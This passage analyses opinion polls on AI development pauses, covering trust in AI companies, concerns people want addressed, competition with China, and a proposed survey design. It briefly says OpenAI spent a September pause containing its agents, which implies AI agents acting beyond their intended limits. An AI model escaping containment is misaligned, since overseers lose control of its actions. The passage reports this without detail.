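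The closest evidence is an August survey by Just Capital (2026), which asked whether a pause would increase people's trust. More than half of respondents said it would increase their trust in AI models, and more than half said the same about AI companies. Among those who opposed a pause, fewer than a third agreed in either case.

However, people may not react to a real pause as they say they would to an imagined one. They may picture a long, industry-wide stop rather than an 11-day stop at one company. Quinnipiac released its poll on trust in AI leaders on 30 September, after OpenAI had announced both of its pauses. Without a matching poll from before August, the results can't show whether the pauses increased trust, but most people were distrustful even after them.

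People may also want companies to use a pause differently from how the companies used theirs. When Just Capital asked supporters of a pause what they most wanted companies to address during it, 21% named data privacy and security, 20% named AI safety, including the risk of losing control, and 16% named accuracy. Another 23% had no specific concern. OpenAI spent its September pause on containing its agents, which would matter most to the supporters who named AI safety.

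Polls about competition with China show that many voters think slowing down has a downside for the country. CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. But The Straits Times reported that 73% of respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% thought the reverse. Neither poll shows whether voters believe that a company suffers when it halts, since a voter may worry that a pause helps China and still suspect that OpenAI gains from it.

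A pollster could describe a real pause and ask people whether they had expected it, whether they think it helped or hurt the company, and why they think the company did it. The same people would also have to rate the company's honesty and the danger of its models, preferably before and after hearing about the pause. If trust in the company rises more among those who think the pause hurt it than among those who think it helped, perceived interest is probably affecting how people judge the halt. If trust rises equally in both groups, people may simply like the pause.
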